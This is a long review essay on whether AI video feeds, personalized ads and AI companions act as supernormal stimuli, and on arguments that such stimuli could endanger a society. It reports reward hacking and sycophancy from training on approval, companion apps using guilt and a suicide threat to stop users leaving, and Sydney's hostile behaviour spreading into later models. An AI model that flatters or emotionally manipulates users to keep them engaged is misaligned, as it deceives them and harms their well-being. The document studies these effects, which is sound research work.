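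This is evidence against the idea that AI-generated video is already irresistible. If it worked on people as the striped rod worked on chicks, users should have found it harder to leave as they saw more of it, but most of Sora's early users seem to have left easily. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Sora had other troubles. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that deepfakes, fake videos of real people, spread on the app despite OpenAI's rules, and that the app cost far more to run than users paid inside it. Those problems help explain why OpenAI closed Sora, but they are a weaker explanation for why people stopped opening it.

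Defenders of the thesis can reply that early products are poor guides. Neither app ran the full loop. Meta's instructions show that users make and post the clips on Vibes, so the feed ranks what people have chosen to create. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) adds that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users, rather than in Sora. It also says that the owners of TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese video app Kwai have their own video generators and vast records of what holds viewers' attention. They could connect the two. Interest in making AI video has also outlived Sora. In March 2026 the video generator Kling, from Kwai's owner, averaged 7.8 million monthly users to Sora's 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). In July, Meta announced its own new video generator in *Introducing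 Muse Image and Muse Video*.

The reply has some merit. Sora and Vibes tested whether people want a separate place to watch one another's AI clips, and most apparently don't. Neither tested a feed that learns to make clips for each viewer. But the lack of a test doesn't support the thesis either. A company that owns a large feed could run one by randomly mixing clips from such a system with human-made ones, then measuring which hold viewers longer and which viewers later say were worth their time. The test would need to run for several months because novelty would inflate the early results.

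### Personalized selling and AI-designed products

There is little evidence that tailoring AI products to one person's weaknesses makes them more effective, although much of the worry about AI concerns such products. In the first experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads*, 400 people compared ads aimed at particular personality traits, such as openness to new experiences. They chose ads by the language model and ads by human experts about equally often (51.1% to 48.9%). Both sets of ads were tailored, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring made people more likely to buy. Equal performance could still matter commercially, because a model can write a million different ads for much less than human experts would charge.

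The brain-imaging work suggests that tailoring images to an individual may strengthen the brain's response. Gu and colleagues scanned their six volunteers again while showing them images generated for their own brains. In some face regions, these images produced stronger responses than images generated for the group or for the other volunteers. In the region the researchers had targeted, however, the advantage over other volunteers' images could have been chance.

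For physical products, there is no comparable evidence that AI-designed foods, toys or cosmetics attract people more than human-designed ones. Testing is also much slower, because a feed can test a clip in seconds, but a food company has to cook a new recipe and find people to taste it. A scoring model could reject most recipes before anyone cooked them, if its predictions held up for foods unlike those it had learned from. To test this approach, a company could let people choose freely among unlabeled snacks, some from its own developers and some that an AI system had tuned to earlier tasters' choices. It would also need to measure how much of each they ate, since in the trials of ultra-processed food people ate more without reporting more pleasure.

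## Do AI companions exploit the need for other people?

An AI companion is a conversational system that people build or use for a continuing emotional relationship. Some people use apps made for this, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Users tell a companion how they feel, and it can answer each of them differently, whereas a video feed has to infer what people like from how long they watch.

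### The case for "hyper attachment"

According to attachment theory, people have an innate tendency to seek out someone protective when they are distressed. Psychologists first used the theory to explain the bond between babies and their caregivers, then extended it to other close relationships. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions trigger this tendency unusually strongly. They are available at any hour, respond to what a person tells them, approve of the person's feelings and seem not to judge. Friends do much of this too, but they aren't always available, they sometimes disagree, and they can tire of hearing about the same problem.

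A companion can also produce messages that express loneliness or hurt. People evolved to comfort others in distress as well as to seek comfort, so De Freitas thinks these messages make a companion harder to leave. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

On this account, feeling heard and cared for is a proxy. If the standard is reproductive fitness, its target was allies who helped people survive and raise children. If the standard is welfare, its target is a relationship with someone who gives real help and company. A chatbot can supply the feeling, and sometimes good advice, but it can't give physical help, such as bringing food to someone who is sick.

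The word "hyper" overstates the evidence. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, but less than that of a pet. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in the comparison. The Replika users had chosen the app and kept using it, and some may have had few close friends to compare it with. To show that a companion is a supernormal stimulus, researchers would have to find that people prefer it to a friend who is just as easy to reach, or respond to it more strongly.

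### Training on approval

An AI companion could become manipulative without anyone planning it. In AI safety, "reward hacking" means that a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might knock over vases to create more. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to get short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. These rewards might be longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings.

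One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Developers commonly train chatbots much as Meta trained its ad-writing model, but they use people's choices between pairs of answers instead of clicks. If people like agreement a little more than they should, the scoring model learns that preference too.

Training a model on people's choices can turn their slight preference for flattery into a large increase in how often the model flatters. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. In a standard version of this method, full training multiplies the odds of flattery by (55/45)^(1/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to flatter in 10% of its answers would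 do so in about 45%.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted how relationship-seeking a language model was, meaning how much it showed personality, simulated feelings and expressed interest in a bond with the user. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the lowest setting they tested to 88.6% at the highest. They also had another AI system rate how relationship-seeking 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 were, and the ratings rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

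These results fit the idea that training on approval makes models friendlier and more sycophantic. They don't prove it, because the researchers changed the model's friendliness directly and did not vary how it was trained. Companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

### A four-week trial

The same study includes the best experiment so far on whether relationship-seeking AI affects people the way a supernormal stimulus might. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Users can easily get a model to drop a written instruction to be friendly or formal, but the vector kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its style.

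The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a model with one of five doses of warmth, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed British policy. The model remembered earlier conversations for half of the participants. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end.

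The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Most measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
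| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in the future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Relationship-seeking AI's advantage in engagement shrank because its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while those of relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19. The gap narrowed by about 7 points between the first session and the twentieth.

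Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI, while the feeling of being understood declined. The researchers conclude that liking and wanting diverged. This is somewhat similar to what happened when people bid more for snacks that combined fat with carbohydrate without liking them more.

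That conclusion depends on treating sadness and stated intentions as measures of wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. A person can be sad that something is over without a strong drive to go back to it. The researchers also paid people to talk to the model, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have returned without payment.

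In one behavioral measure, participants could leave at once at the end or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. People who had talked to the AI for a month were about twice as likely to do this as people in a related study who had talked to it once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Overall, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI. These results give weaker support for a growing drive than the questionnaires do.

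The lack of a health benefit is easier to interpret, because the result for emotional health was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

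These comparisons are all between kinds of AI conversation. Kirk and colleagues also compared people with a group that had hardly any AI use, having talked to the model only once. People were no better or worse off than that group after a month of emotional conversations, but slightly better off after a month of policy conversations. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken time from something more useful without doing direct harm, but the lack of random assignment makes this uncertain too.

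### Wanting it more and liking it less

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, and 18% came to like and want it less. Another 14% liked it more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence.

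The study reports the added risk as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who would have to use one kind of AI instead of another for one more person to show the bad outcome. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI, so the risk was 1/23, or about 4 percentage points, higher. It was 11 for relationship-seeking AI with emotional topics compared with relationship-avoiding AI with political topics, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

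The study's odds ratios imply rates of roughly 25% versus 21% in the first comparison and roughly 27% versus 18% in the second. So even with a cold, formal model, about a fifth of people fit the pattern. The sorting used only the direction of each person's change, so someone whose liking dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counted among the 23%. The "harm" is a pattern of questionnaire answers over four weeks, not a diagnosis, and these people did not necessarily have trouble stopping.

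### More warmth is not always better

The model at +0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, and participants were also most likely to see it as a friend. The warmest model, at +1, was less appealing, although it should have been the most appealing if relationship-seeking worked like the brightness of an egg. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find a machine unsettling when it displays too much emotion or claims to have lived through things. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because they had checked that the strongest dose did not make the model noticeably less coherent.

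This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that users will keep responding more as companies add warmth. The peak resembles the bliss point for sugar, which limits how sweet people want a drink to be but not how much of it they drink. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28, approaching the most appealing dose.

A company's choice will also depend on when it asks users to rate its AI. Users favor relationship-seeking AI much more strongly after a first conversation than they do a month later, so a developer that trains on brief conversations will overestimate how much people will keep liking it. A developer that asks again after a month would have less reason to add warmth, but one that counts return visits might still add it if people come back because they want more companionship.

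The trial tested one way of making Llama-3.1-70B warmer, and that model was already much smaller than the leading ones at the time. A more capable system might show a lot of warmth without seeming false, which would move the peak. The peak's exact position is also uncertain because the trial tested only five levels of warmth.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

People feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and were less lonely after the conversations than before. Their loneliness fell more than other people had predicted. De Freitas's later paper reports that the relief was similar to that from talking to a human stranger and greater than from watching YouTube or writing a journal. But the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

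Texting another student for two weeks reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a short journal entry each day. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a peer or the chatbot, so the difference did not come from more texting. Li had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the peer, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

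De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which could have favored the human. De Freitas also notes that a fellow student can introduce someone to other people. That is part of what a real acquaintance offers, so it helps explain the result and is no reason to dismiss it.

De Freitas also cites a more favorable trial, in which students who used a wellness companion for six weeks became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who got no app. But the comparison group had no assigned daily activity, and taking part in one may help by itself. Li's study controlled for this with a group that kept a journal, and the chatbot had no advantage over journaling.

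The largest trial of ordinary chatbot use can't settle the question because everyone in it used a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time socializing. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

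People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. Average daily use was 4.4 minutes for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive voice. People thus spent longer with the more humanlike versions, as the supernormal account predicts. Yet for the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. These advantages faded among heavy users.

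Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who used chatbots more for social purposes later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly lead to lower scores. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small.

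*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Those who used it more at the end of the year tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. The combined effect is very small. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would be about 0.17 × 0.14 = 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through reduced time with people, or less than one percentile point for someone at the median.

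Even that may not be an effect of the chatbot. The researchers measured time with people only in the final survey, so users may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of others. Of the 1,182 users who took the first survey, only 439 took the second, mostly because many had left the website that recruited them. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they had no group of non-users to compare with the users.

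These studies provide much stronger evidence that AI companions bring brief relief than that they bring lasting relief. The studies also give some reason to worry about heavy use, though nobody has yet assigned people to heavy use and compared them with people who use no AI.

### Companions that discourage leaving

There is better evidence that companion apps try to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. Another AI model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% got a manipulative reply. These replies used guilt, hinted at a secret or a new photo, or described the character physically holding the user back.

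The researchers then tested such replies on American adults in controlled chats. The replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The absolute increase may still be small, since most people stop soon after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. In a later experiment, manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others.

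Farewells appeared in only 12–23% of conversations in the three sets of chats the researchers examined. If those rates hold for the six apps, about 4–9% of conversations would include a manipulative farewell. The most involved users would encounter more, because more than half of the longest chats contained a farewell.

Companion apps have other ways to keep people using them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found misleading or manipulative design in all of them. One had slot-machine games, and another showed a diary that made the character seem active while the app was closed. The study did not measure how users responded.

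Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and asked for care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Thirteen participants shared parts of their chats, which confirm that the companions sent some of these messages. The participants came mostly from online communities, so their experiences may be more intense than most users'.

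Of all the evidence on companions, the audits' findings of manipulative replies come closest to showing adversarial failure. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners gain when people stay longer. The audits can't show that anyone designed each manipulative reply. A model could have learned the same lines from romantic fiction in its training data, and a company that keeps whatever makes users stay has little reason to remove them.

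They also show that a companion can prolong a conversation without becoming more attractive. A person who stays because a character seems hurt may be enjoying the conversation less than before. Researchers who measured only time spent would mistake the longer conversation for a stronger liking.

The most serious reported outcomes are too rare for the trials to measure. Rauh and colleagues cite allegations that chatbots contributed to several suicides. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. These accounts concern different people and products, and they can't show how often either outcome occurs.

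### Do companions replace people or fill an absence?

Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend on the question asked. In the survey before their 2025 trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose systems, and few to dedicated companion apps. The participants had signed up for online research, so they may use AI more than other people their age.

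A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas summarizes, gives much higher figures. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. But about a third used one for social interaction, which included practicing conversation and role-play as well as friendship, and only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support. The 72% therefore includes many teenagers who tried a companion out of curiosity or for fun.

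Whether an AI companion harms someone depends on what they would have done otherwise. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a companion both with having no companion and with having a better-designed one. An app that uses guilt to keep people talking can be worse for them than a better-designed companion, even if it is better than none.

Li's trial shows why the first comparison matters. A student who talks to a chatbot instead of texting another student gives up most of a 9% fall in loneliness, but loses nothing if the alternative was writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers also supplied a willing partner, which lonely people often lack, so knowing that a stranger would help more is little use to someone who has no one to text.

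There is evidence both that companions replace other people and that they fill in when other people are absent. About a third of the American teenagers had chosen to talk to a companion rather than an available person about something serious, so the companion replaced a person at least for that conversation. In Folk and Dunn's study, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, which would make sense if they were trying to fill a gap. The same person could do both, starting with a companion because no friend is around and later using it even when a friend is available.

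AI companions don't necessarily help people who lack friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. They may have sought support because they were already unhappy, but the finding is no evidence that companions make up for missing friends.

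De Freitas proposes a more specific explanation for replacement, that people give a companion the care they would otherwise have given to others. If so, users who feel most responsible for their companion should withdraw most from other people, even if they don't rely on it for comfort. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people a companion that expresses needs or one that doesn't, then recording how much time they spend with friends and family over several months. A third group without a companion would show whether either version changed people's social lives.

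In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips. Chips are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, Dunn suggests, but they shouldn't replace better food. The comparison fits the evidence on brief relief, but a chatbot can also help people talk to each other. In an experiment, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI system, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

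## Could such stimuli endanger a whole civilization?

Some writers think supernormal stimuli could do more than harm individual users, and could leave a whole society unable to keep itself going. Their argument needs five premises:

1. People can make stimuli much stronger than the ones human responses evolved for, and can keep making them stronger.
2. Competition rewards sellers for doing this, even past the point where buyers come to harm.
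3. People can't reliably resist.
4. The harm reaches most people at about the same time and damages something a society needs, such as births, work or the ability to govern itself.
5. By the time people recognize the harm, it is too late to correct it.

Because this argument depends on five premises, it can be weaker than any one of them. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 17%.

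### Three versions of the argument

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky noted that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and asked what would stop sellers from making games even more absorbing. Sellers have a reason to stop before players lose their jobs, since someone with no income can't pay for a subscription, but competition gives them a reason to continue. Yudkowsky suggested that a seller who made a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. The essay ends with Simon Funk's novel *After Life*, in which the human species dies out because artificial children are more fun to raise than real ones. Yudkowsky wondered whether birth rates in rich societies are already falling for a similar reason, as the alternatives to raising children become more tempting.

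The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller had already applied a similar idea to every intelligent species. In the 1940s, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of intelligent life if it is common in the galaxy. *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (Miller, 2006) answers that intelligent species become absorbed in virtual pleasures and stop sending signals or exploring space. What Miller calls "fitness-faking" technology supplies the cues of reproductive fitness with less effort than the real thing requires. In his account, most species give in to this "Great Temptation" and gradually die out, while a few lineages with more self-control survive.

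This is a weak answer to Fermi because it has to hold for almost every civilization. If a thousand civilizations had reached this stage and 99% had given in, ten would be left, and Miller describes the survivors as patient and hardworking, which would make them good at exploring space. At most, the temptation could explain a delay. Miller's claim about humans could still be true if we haven't heard from aliens for some other reason.

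*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require anyone to be addicted. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because these systems needed people to run them. Songs, customs and ideologies, for example, have always needed people to pass them on. One that ruined the people who carried it usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems come to produce, select and pass on much of culture, a harmful custom or ideology could keep spreading whatever happened to people.

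AI could also speed up the search for whatever holds people's attention. People slowly learn to recognize new risks, as they did with spam email and social media algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues call this shared understanding cultural "antibodies". Faster change leaves less time to develop them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-generated media could converge on supernormal stimuli far more powerful than today's social networks.

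Their argument doesn't depend on that warning. They give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, and those conversations ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then easily fall into similar behavior. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. People could therefore lose influence over their culture even if nobody made an irresistible product.

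### Why markets could record harm as success

Little of this would show up in sales figures. Economists usually measure a product's value to people by what they pay for it, or by how much money they would accept to give it up. These measures work well when people buy what is good for them, but they also count regretted purchases as gains. Suppose someone spends $1 on snacks and, years later, $2 on treating an illness the snacks helped to cause. Both purchases add to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, and statisticians subtract nothing for the illness. Free apps have no price, so companies track hours of use instead, without separating the hours people regret from those they planned.

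The usual measure can go wrong even when people have perfect self-control. In the Becker Friedman Institute study, TikTok and Instagram looked valuable to students partly because being the only one left out was so unpleasant. A company could therefore raise the usual measure without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which put much less pressure on non-users, they found that people were better off because the apps existed. So a general dislike of technology doesn't explain why so many students would have preferred the social media platforms gone.

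Kulveit and colleagues describe how measures such as GDP could mislead people about a whole economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, which gives people a lot of influence over what companies produce. If AI systems came to control a growing share of spending, GDP could rise quickly while less and less of it served human needs. Supernormal stimuli would cause a different failure, in which people still directed the economy, but toward things that were bad for them.

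### Does competition push sellers past the point of harm?

Sellers can make some stimuli stronger than natural ones, but beyond some point, exaggerating a feature further often makes it less appealing. Many people like sweetness best at about the level found in fruit, and in the four-week British trial the warmest AI model was less appealing than a slightly less warm one. For stimuli to keep getting stronger, AI would have to find new features to exaggerate as the old ones stopped working. The images that machines evolved to excite single neurons suggest this is possible, but the early AI video feeds were far from irresistible.

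Yudkowsky's 5% was only an illustration, and it would require customers who switch very easily. Suppose two games start out equally popular, and the odds that a customer picks one over the other equal the ratio of their appeal raised to some power k. The higher k is, the more sensitive customers are to small differences in appeal. The table shows what happens when one game becomes 5% more appealing.

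| Sensitivity k | Share of its customers the rival loses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 22.5 | 50% |

Players who have friends in a game or months of progress in it are unlikely to be as sensitive as the last row requires. But a seller who gains only 2.4% still has a reason to make the improvement, and so does a rival who wants to win those customers back.

Sellers also have a reason not to ruin their customers, but it may be too weak. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a game that kills its players is bad for the industry but can still be good for the company that makes it. Suppose an ordinary game loses 10% of its players to burnout each year, and a more addictive one loses 15%. A company can sell the ordinary game and split the market equally with a rival, or sell the addictive one and take the whole market. If no new players arrive, the company will have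 more players with the addictive game for about 12 years, which is longer than most companies plan ahead. If the rival then copies it, they split the market again, and players burn out faster.

Customers who notice that a product harms them will stop buying it, so competition is most likely to reward harmful products when the harm is slow, hard to trace to the product, or mostly suffered by someone else.

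### Does willpower run out?

Yudkowsky argued that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, and that supernormal stimuli probably use it up faster than the temptations our ancestors faced. Psychologists call this supposed exhaustion "ego depletion" and usually test it by giving people two tasks in a row. If self-control runs out, people whose first task demanded a lot of it should do worse on the second than people whose first task was easy.

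An early review that combined many experiments found a medium-sized ego-depletion effect, but later reviews found signs of bias and questioned whether the effect existed. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same experiment and found an effect close to zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a second attempt, in which each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures. The effect was again tiny, and the data fit the absence of an effect four times better than the modest effect the researchers had specified in advance.

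Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the first task in such studies had been too easy. They had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from targets appearing on a screen, against their reflex. People then did a second task, responding to some signals and holding back on others, and this time the researchers found a clear effect.

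| Study | Participants | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 2,141 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| 2021 multisite test | 3,531 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

With an effect of 0.04, someone who did the easy first task would outperform someone who did the hard one about 51% of the time, compared with about 59% for an effect of 0.33. Long, demanding work may therefore weaken self-control somewhat, as people would expect from ordinary tiredness. None of these studies tested whether a stronger temptation drains willpower faster, which is the part of the theory that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

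The failed replications weaken Yudkowsky's explanation of why people give in, but people may give in for other reasons. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused about a third of social media use in their experiment, and that estimate doesn't assume that willpower gets used up.

### Can people avoid what tempts them?

Economists reply that people don't need much willpower if they can avoid temptation. Someone who can't resist candy can look for a workplace without a vending machine, and a supermarket can attract such customers by keeping candy away from the checkout. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had never bought the online game World of Warcraft because they expected to become addicted. If enough people do this, the most addictive products will lose sales.

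Research on self-control supports this reply. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel (2026) found that people with high self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and were selective about which desires they indulged. Both were associated with greater well-being. It isn't clear whether people do this on purpose or as a result of planning their lives well. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which students' deliberate use of willpower made no difference to whether they reached their long-term goals. The researchers recommended removing temptations instead, though their data came entirely from the students' own reports.

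Avoidance works only if people know they have a problem, and critics of the economists usually argue that people underestimate theirs. In the social media experiment, Allcott and colleagues measured this underestimate by repeatedly reminding participants of their recent use and then asking them to predict their future use. People in the control group guessed too low by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Of those who could set time limits, 78% chose limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks.

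People correctly predicted that cutting down for a while would lead them to use the apps less afterward, but they were much worse at acting on that knowledge. The researchers told some participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down. Someone who took habits into account would have started early, to make the paid weeks easier. These participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for such a person, and it may have been zero.

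Temptations are also harder to avoid when they come on a device that people need. A person can stay out of a casino but may have to work at a laptop with millions of distractions on it, an example from *The age of superstimuli*. An AI system that helps with someone's job during the day can be their companion in the evening. Still, the evidence doesn't suggest that most people are helpless. Many use such products more than they would like, but they know roughly how much they use them and accept help when it is easy to get.

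### Would the harm reach enough people?

Supernormal stimuli could harm many people without threatening civilization. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, but 42% didn't want to change it. Most thought their phone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse.

If the experiment's average of 48 unwanted minutes a day applied to all 254 million American users of social media, they would lose about 203 million hours a day, as much time as 25 million people spend at work in an eight-hour day. But much of that time probably comes from other leisure or from sleep, and the loss is spread over so many people that nearly all of them can still do the things others depend on. A product could endanger a society only if it also kept people from doing those things.

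Differences between people protect a society because those who are less attracted to a product can keep the society running. This protection is weaker when one person's use draws in others. Allcott and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out this effect. If some people use an app too much because of poor self-control, others may join to avoid missing out and then form habits too.

Differences between countries also make it less likely that the same harm will reach everyone at the same time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over both companies and public debate. These differences would help less if people around the world relied on a few AI models, because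 a change to one model could affect users in many countries at once.

### Do entertaining products explain falling birth rates?

Of the harms these writers mention, a fall in births is the easiest to measure and could, in principle, end a society. Women worldwide averaged about five children in the 1960s and now average a little over two. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration, and most rich countries are below this. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. If it stayed there, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

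Demographers have other explanations for most of the long decline in birth rates. When fewer children die, parents don't need as many births to have the family they want. Women who spend longer in school and have paid jobs tend to start families later, and they give up more income to have children. Contraception makes it easier for people to have only the children they want. Children are more expensive in a city than on a farm, where they can help with the work. Demographers disagree about how much each factor matters, and the answer varies by country.

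The timing doesn't fit the idea that entertainment was the main cause of falling birth rates. Miller claims that after the invention of the printing press, people read more novels and had fewer children. But in England, women had more children over the eighteenth century, as novels were becoming popular. American women were having about 3.7 children each in the late 1950s, when television was spreading to most homes. In Bangladesh, the birth rate fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1970s to about 2.3 in 2011, when very few people there used the internet.

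Entertainment may still have contributed to the more recent fall in birth rates in many rich countries since about 2008, while smartphones were spreading. But this period also included a financial crisis, rising housing costs in many cities and a fall in the share of young adults living with a partner. If phones, games or AI companions reduce births, they may do it by keeping people from meeting partners. Comparing similar places that got fast internet at different times would test this better than looking at national trends.

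As with contraception, fewer births don't by themselves show that people are worse off. Surveys from rich countries are better evidence of lost welfare, because people there want about two children on average but have fewer. Those who have fewer than they wanted usually give money, work, health or the lack of a suitable partner as reasons. Their answers can't rule out entertainment, since they might not recognize its influence, but the gap doesn't show that entertainment is responsible either.

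A fall in births could also limit itself. Miller expects that people who resist the temptation will have more children and eventually replace everyone else, and he thinks religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism are already doing so. Suppose 1% of a population has three children per woman and the rest have 1.5. If all the children keep their parents' way of life, the small group becomes the majority in seven generations, or about 200 years. If 30% of its children leave in each generation and live like everyone else, the group levels off at 40% of the population, and the whole population then grows slowly instead of dying out. In both cases the society changes a great deal but survives. Its members may not be happier, since this process favors whoever has the most children.

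### Would correction come too late?

Miller thinks fitness-faking technology evolves faster than people's resistance to it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to widen the gap. Research also lags behind the technology. If a harm takes ten years to appear and companies update the product every year, researchers who measure the harm will be studying a ten-year-old version. *The age of superstimuli* adds that addictive algorithms would be even harder to ban than addictive drugs.

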